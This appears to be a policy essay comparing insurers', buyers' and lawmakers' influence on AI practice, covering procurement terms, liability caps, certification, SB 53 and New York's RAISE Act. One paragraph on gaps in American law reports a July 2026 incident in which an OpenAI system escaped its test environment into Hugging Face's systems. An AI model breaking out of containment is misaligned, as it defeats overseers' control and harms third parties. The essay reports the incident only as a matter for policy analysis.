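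Even Lin accepted that the department can choose any AI supplier it likes, and her ruling doesn't stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. The courts are deciding whether the government, as a buyer, can also cut a supplier off from other customers. Anthropic estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than its military contract, worth up to $200 million.

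The Pentagon's ability to buy elsewhere had already influenced Anthropic, which gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before the government punished it. Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. When several developers sell similar models, a buyer that wants fewer limits can usually find one that will accept its terms.

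Loosening an AI system's limits for a customer isn't always unsafe. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to allow uses that fit its mission and expertise. A disease agency has good reasons to ask questions that a developer might not want its system to answer for everyone. This is one of the clearest documented cases of a customer changing what an AI system would do.

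### Europe's model clauses

A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission publishes model clauses that public buyers in Europe can use in AI contracts. The clauses, updated in March 2025, borrow heavily from the EU's AI Act. They require the supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, keep records, let people oversee the system, and meet accuracy levels that the parties set in an annex. They come in a full version for systems that the Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems.

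The annex is the most useful difference from the American terms. A city buying a benefits chatbot could use it to require that the chatbot answer 95% of a set of 500 questions correctly, and could terminate the contract if it fell short, without arguing about whether the supplier had made reasonable efforts. The lighter version also lets a city require more than the Act does. But the clauses are voluntary, and a city that leaves the annex vague gains little from them.

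### Questionnaires and certificates

Private companies usually check AI suppliers through their existing security review. They send a questionnaire, which may ask where the supplier stores data, whether it trains models on customers' information, and how it tests for false answers. The supplier's sales team wants to finish quickly, and the buyer rarely has time to verify the answers. Insurers that relied on application forms had the same problem, but a buyer has a further reason to be lenient if its own managers have already decided they want the product.

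A certificate can replace some of this work. The main one for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To earn it, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor checks that the company does these things, usually with a visit each year and a full reassessment every three years.

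The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how well its AI performs. Two suppliers whose chatbots are wrong 2% and 10% of the time could both earn it if they measure their errors, decide what level is acceptable, and follow their own procedures. The company also chooses which parts of its business the auditor examines. AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, comes closer to what a buyer wants to know because it includes regular tests of the agent.

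A management standard can still make AI safer. A company that has never recorded its chatbot's mistakes will probably find some when it starts. But no published study seems to compare suppliers' error rates before and after certification, or before and after a large customer imposed new terms. Buyers could make this comparison fairly easily by running a fixed set of test questions when each supplier bids and again each year. So far, there is evidence that buyers can get suppliers to produce documents, but much less evidence about whether the products improve.

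Private companies could ask for GSA's terms on model changes, but most would struggle to get them. Zava warns buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. A supplier with thousands of customers can't easily give each one notice, early access and time for testing on a different schedule, and it has little reason to try for a small customer. A small buyer could more realistically ask for the right to stay on the old model for a fixed period, such as 60 days, while it runs its own tests.

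### Who pays when the AI fails

Suppliers also set conditions for buyers. The big developers' standard business terms typically limit the developer's total liability to about what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits.

Suppose a retailer pays a developer $60,000 a year for a model, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the model makes a mistake that costs the retailer $2 million, for example by mispricing thousands of products, the retailer could recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss. If its insurance excludes generative AI, it would bear the other $1.94 million itself.

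The cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the mistake. A safeguard that removed the risk would save the retailer an average of $20,000 a year but the developer only $600. The retailer would pay extra for the safeguard if it knew about it and could check that it worked, but it usually knows much less about the model than the developer does. Fear of losing customers also gives developers a reason to be careful, though mainly about mistakes that customers notice and can trace to the model.

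There is a reasonable case for liability caps. Unlike the customer, a developer doesn't know whether its model will be used to write birthday cards or to set the prices of thousands of products. If the developer had to pay for every loss, it would charge the birthday card company for the retailer's risk. A cap also gives the customer a reason to check the model's work.

Developers usually treat copyright claims differently from other claims. Many promise to defend business customers and pay the damages if someone sues over the model's output, as long as the customer hasn't switched off the filters or deliberately copied someone's work. These developers bear much of the cost of copyright claims, so they have a strong reason to stop their models from reproducing books and a weaker one to stop them from giving a retailer the wrong price.

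The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined this problem in the UK in December 2025. It found that developers can use contracts to pass risk to the organisations that use their AI, and that those organisations and the people affected by their decisions may have to bear it. A liability cap binds only the customer who agreed to it, so an injured outsider can still sue the developer, but may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model that even the customer can't examine.

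Large buyers can negotiate, but even the US government, which has the power to override a supplier's standard terms, accepted a limit on what suppliers owe for removing a failed system. A buyer with less power could concentrate on the failures that only the developer can prevent. It could ask for a higher liability cap when an update breaks something the buyer had tested, and accept the standard cap for mistakes its own staff should have caught.

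## Do these conditions shape AI practice more than law does?

CSIS argues that for most American businesses, law is not currently a stronger influence on AI than the conditions set by insurers and buyers, even though a law applies to every company within its scope and those conditions apply only to companies that want the cover or the contract.

### The case for private conditions

Insurers can change their terms quickly, because most business policies last a year. Legislators have moved more slowly on AI. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, but its main duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and credit decisions, were not due to start until 2 August 2026. Six days before then, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery will now start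 in August 2028. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat this as a broad pause, and the same amendment banned some further uses of AI. An insurer could rewrite a customer's annual policy three times between the Act coming into force and the first high-risk duties taking effect.

The European Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and the European Parliament declined to contest the decision, Riedenstein reports. The directive aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

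In the United States, Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Trump administration has also opposed state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have overridden them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

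Private conditions also reach far more companies. The state laws on advanced AI apply to a handful of developers, while insurers sell policies to restaurants, roofers and law firms. CSIS forecasts that, unless major legislation passes, legislatures will write very few of the rules that determine what most American businesses can do with AI in 2027.

CSIS illustrates the power of insurance with oil tankers. Nearly every major oil port requires ships to have liability insurance. When the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance in 2012 for tankers carrying Iranian oil, Iran's exports plummeted. But ports check a tanker's insurance before it docks, while an accountant can use a chatbot without anyone checking their insurance. Losing AI cover makes a mistake more expensive but doesn't prevent anyone from using AI. It comes close to a ban only when a customer, lender or regulator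 insists on proof of AI cover, and many customers who ask for proof of insurance don't yet ask whether it covers AI.

### Laws that already apply

AI companies already face more law than a count of stalled AI bills suggests. A company can't legally sell software that qualifies as a medical device without going through the FDA's process. Businesses that use AI must also obey laws that don't mention it. For example, the tutoring company that settled over its AI hiring decisions faced a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

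Some newer laws, such as California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deal specifically with frontier developers. The law firm ZwillGen explains that large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. SB 53 bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether they follow their framework. This ban may be the most important rule, because a company could previously abandon a voluntary safety promise with little legal risk. The law also protects whistleblowers, who are often the only people able to notice violations.

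New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). These larger developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, while all developers of covered models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026)). Illinois has passed a similar law that also starts in 2027. KPMG (2026) identifies its yearly independent audits as the main addition to the California and New York model.

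The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act, including risk assessment and incident reporting for the most powerful models. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover from August 2026. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes, and 3% of that half-year's revenue alone would be $489 million. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million, even if an incident kills more than 50 people, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out.

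The American laws have other gaps. SB 53 did not cover a July 2026 breach in which an OpenAI system got out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the law, considers the omission a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York's law might miss a similar case, because it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident when someone is killed or injured. The law and its reporting duty also depend on the computing power used to train a model, so a dangerous model trained with less could fall outside them.

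Enforcement is only beginning. In September, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

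There is little evidence yet that these laws have changed what developers do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and proposals up to June 2026, finds that the state bills that became law matched what the industry was already doing, while stricter ones failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the governors signed them. Laws that match existing practices can still stop companies from dropping those practices, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of developers' behaviour before and after SB 53.

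On 12 June 2026 the federal government used export controls, not any of these laws, to block people who weren't US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This is the clearest recent case of government power changing access to a frontier model. No insurer is known to have restricted a developer's model that abruptly.

### Law and private conditions for three kinds of company

The table compares the two kinds of rule for medical AI makers, businesses that use AI, and frontier developers.

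| Company and source of rules | Who must comply | What they must do | Who checks | If they fail | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI makers: the FDA | Anyone selling software that counts as a device | Usually show it is about as safe and effective as a product on sale | The FDA, before sale | They can't legally sell it | Over 1,300 devices have gone through the process |
| Medical AI makers: payers | Makers whose customers need reimbursement | Often show that patients benefit | CMS, its contractors and private insurers | Hospitals get no separate payment | Billing is concentrated in a few tools; few trials measure health |
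| Businesses using AI: law | Every business | Avoid discrimination, carelessness and deception; EU high-risk duties from December 2027 | Courts and agencies, mostly after harm | Damages, fines and settlements | Some settlements; no measured change in AI errors |
| Businesses using AI: insurers and customers | Those that want cover or contracts | Answer questionnaires, pass audits or accept exclusions | Insurers and auditors, sometimes nobody | No cover, a refused claim or a lost sale | More documents and some testing; no before-and-after results |
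| Frontier developers: law | The largest developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | State offices and the EU's AI Office | Fines | Voluntary frameworks became legal duties |
| Frontier developers: insurers and buyers | Those that want cover or contracts | Meet insurers' terms, which are mostly secret, or buyers' terms | Few outsiders | Lost cover or contracts | Anthropic loosened its limits for military customers |

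Before a medical AI product goes on sale, law affects its safety more than payers do. Developers have accuracy evidence because the FDA requires it. After that, payers have more influence over which tools hospitals use and on which patients. Payers could also push developers to run trials that measure patients' health, but so far they have mostly failed to do so.

The claim that private conditions matter more than law is most plausible for ordinary businesses that use AI. Discrimination and negligence law sets out what harm a company must avoid, but not how to test a chatbot or who should approve the chatbot's refunds. An AI insurer or a large customer can specify both. But relatively few businesses have bought AI insurance, and the more common private condition is an exclusion, which specifies no precautions. Neither law nor private pressure had secured even basic precautions by 2025. In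 an IBM survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper controls on who could access their AI systems.

Nobody has yet measured whether exclusions slow businesses' adoption of AI, and forecasts differ. CSIS says adoption will "undoubtedly" slow if insurers exclude AI at the next round of renewals. Riedenstein says only that it might slow for a time, until better safety standards reassure insurers and their customers. Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. The effect would be easier to measure if insurers published the share of policies with an AI exclusion. Researchers could then compare adoption between firms that had lost cover and similar firms that had not.

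For frontier developers, insurers currently matter less than law. The richest developers can do without insurance, and insurers don't offer them enough cover to have much at stake. A large buyer can have more influence but may use it against safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions. Buyers push for safety only on the risks they care about, and a military customer may see a safeguard as an obstacle.

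### Private conditions rest on law

The main objection to the claim is that none of these private conditions would work without public decisions.

Liability insurance depends on the law that makes companies pay for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which they said wrongly implied that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. Suppose a company's AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 million of harm, and the company's insurer would pay all of it. The insurer would pay an average of $200,000 a year. An inspection that halves the risk would save it $100,000, so it would be willing to spend $50,000 on one. If a legislature then capped damages at $2 million, the system would be just as dangerous, but the same inspection would save the insurer only $10,000,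 so it would stop inspecting.

The withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI liability directive similarly weakens insurers' role in regulating AI. The directive would have made it easier for victims to win claims over AI, giving insurers more reason to care about how their customers use it. Supporters of private regulation therefore can't treat the withdrawal only as evidence that insurers are replacing the law.

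FDA authorisation makes payment for medical devices possible. State officials must approve the exclusions that many insurers want to add to their policies. Governments can also steer insurers. CSIS reports that China has announced measures to make AI insurance more available and affordable because it wants companies to adopt AI faster. Even the tanker example supports the objection, since governments ordered the withdrawal of insurance in 2012.

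Medicare raises a different problem, because its conditions are themselves federal rules. CMS writes them under powers from Congress, takes public comments and answers to courts. If its payment decisions count as law, the best-documented evidence of "payers" regulating AI, including the spread of FFR-CT and the drop in steroid injections under WISeR, becomes evidence of law's influence instead. The remaining evidence would concern private health insurers, which often follow Medicare.

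This narrows the claim considerably but doesn't refute it, because insurers and payers still make decisions that the law leaves open. The law lets insurers exclude AI from coverage but doesn't require them to, and FDA authorisation lets hospitals buy a device but doesn't determine whether Medicare will pay for it. These conditions also depend on law less in some areas than in others. State regulators, for example, have rejected very few AI exclusions, and their model bulletin on AI, adopted in 2023, governs how insurers use AI in their own business, not which AI risks they must cover.

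The claim is partly right, because private conditions often settle what the law leaves open. The law can leave a great deal open for a business using a chatbot, but much less for a company selling a medical device. It is misleading to say that private rules outrank the law, because a legislature can change the conditions insurers set by changing who is liable, but an insurer can't change the law by rewriting a policy.

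### Unelected rule-makers

CSIS calls insurance "The Regulator No One Elected", and the objection to insurers regulating AI concerns both their accountability and their motives. An insurer cares about harm that leads to claims. If a chatbot gives 100,000 people bad advice that costs each of them $20, the total harm is $2 million, but few people will sue over $20. Unless a lawyer combines their claims, the insurer pays little and has little reason to ask for a better chatbot. A public regulator can act on that harm without waiting for a lawsuit.

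A company also has fewer ways to challenge an insurer. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court for treating it unfairly, but a business that an insurer refuses to cover usually has to look for another insurer. Being able to switch protects the business when insurers compete on terms, but offers little protection if most of them adopt the same standard exclusion.

Defenders of private rules reply that public rules often arrive late or not at all. CSIS's main example is cybersecurity, which Congress began debating in the mid-1990s. For years the main federal results were rules for health data and financial firms, both dating from 2003. An incident reporting law followed in 2022. CSIS argues that in the meantime insurers set the standards companies followed.

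The history of cyber insurance doesn't support this reply very well. Insurers became strict about measures such as multi-factor authentication only after ransomware losses jumped in 2019 and 2020, so they weren't much faster than Congress. Legislatures can also act quickly. California's governor signed SB 53 in late September 2025 and it took effect in January 2026, sooner than many companies would see a new clause in their insurance policies.

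The new state laws also leave much of the rule-making to private companies. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this arrangement, arguing that developers have much of the expertise and that legislators need better evidence before writing detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also supports compulsory transparency as the right starting point. Developers, like underwriters, are unelected, but elected legislators chose this arrangement and can tighten it, and the state can punish a developer that lies.

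Insurers could face similar checks. Weil, who wants the law to require frontier developers to buy insurance, would make those insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For ordinary business insurance, states could require insurers to report how many policies exclude AI and how many AI claims they deny. That would let elected representatives see what underwriters were doing, though it wouldn't make underwriters accountable to voters.

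### Could private rules crowd out public ones?

Private rules could also make public ones less likely. Legislators can point to insurers or certificates as a reason not to act, and a government that leaves inspection to others may never learn how to do it. In cybersecurity, Schwarcz and Wolff attribute the long delay in passing a federal reporting law to hopes that insurers would collect the data.

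There is little sign of this happening with AI so far. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws while insurers were preparing or filing AI exclusions. Congress has mainly argued about whether to override the states and how heavily to regulate the industry.

Private rules can also become public ones, as fire codes did. States have similarly written AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks into law. But laws that copy what an industry already does leave out what it resists. California and New York dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their laws in this way, although Illinois has since adopted audits. New York's governor has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

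Public reporting could strengthen private insurance as well. Insurers need data on AI failures, and the new laws require developers to report some of them. But New York has exempted its incident reports from its public records law, so insurers won't learn from individual reports unless the state shares them. It could share anonymised summaries without revealing a developer's secrets.

The worry about expertise is harder to dismiss because New York's office is so new and small. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is better placed. By mid-2026 it had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, but the agreements are voluntary. A government can keep its own expertise while insurers develop theirs, as in nuclear power, where both have inspected the same plants for decades.
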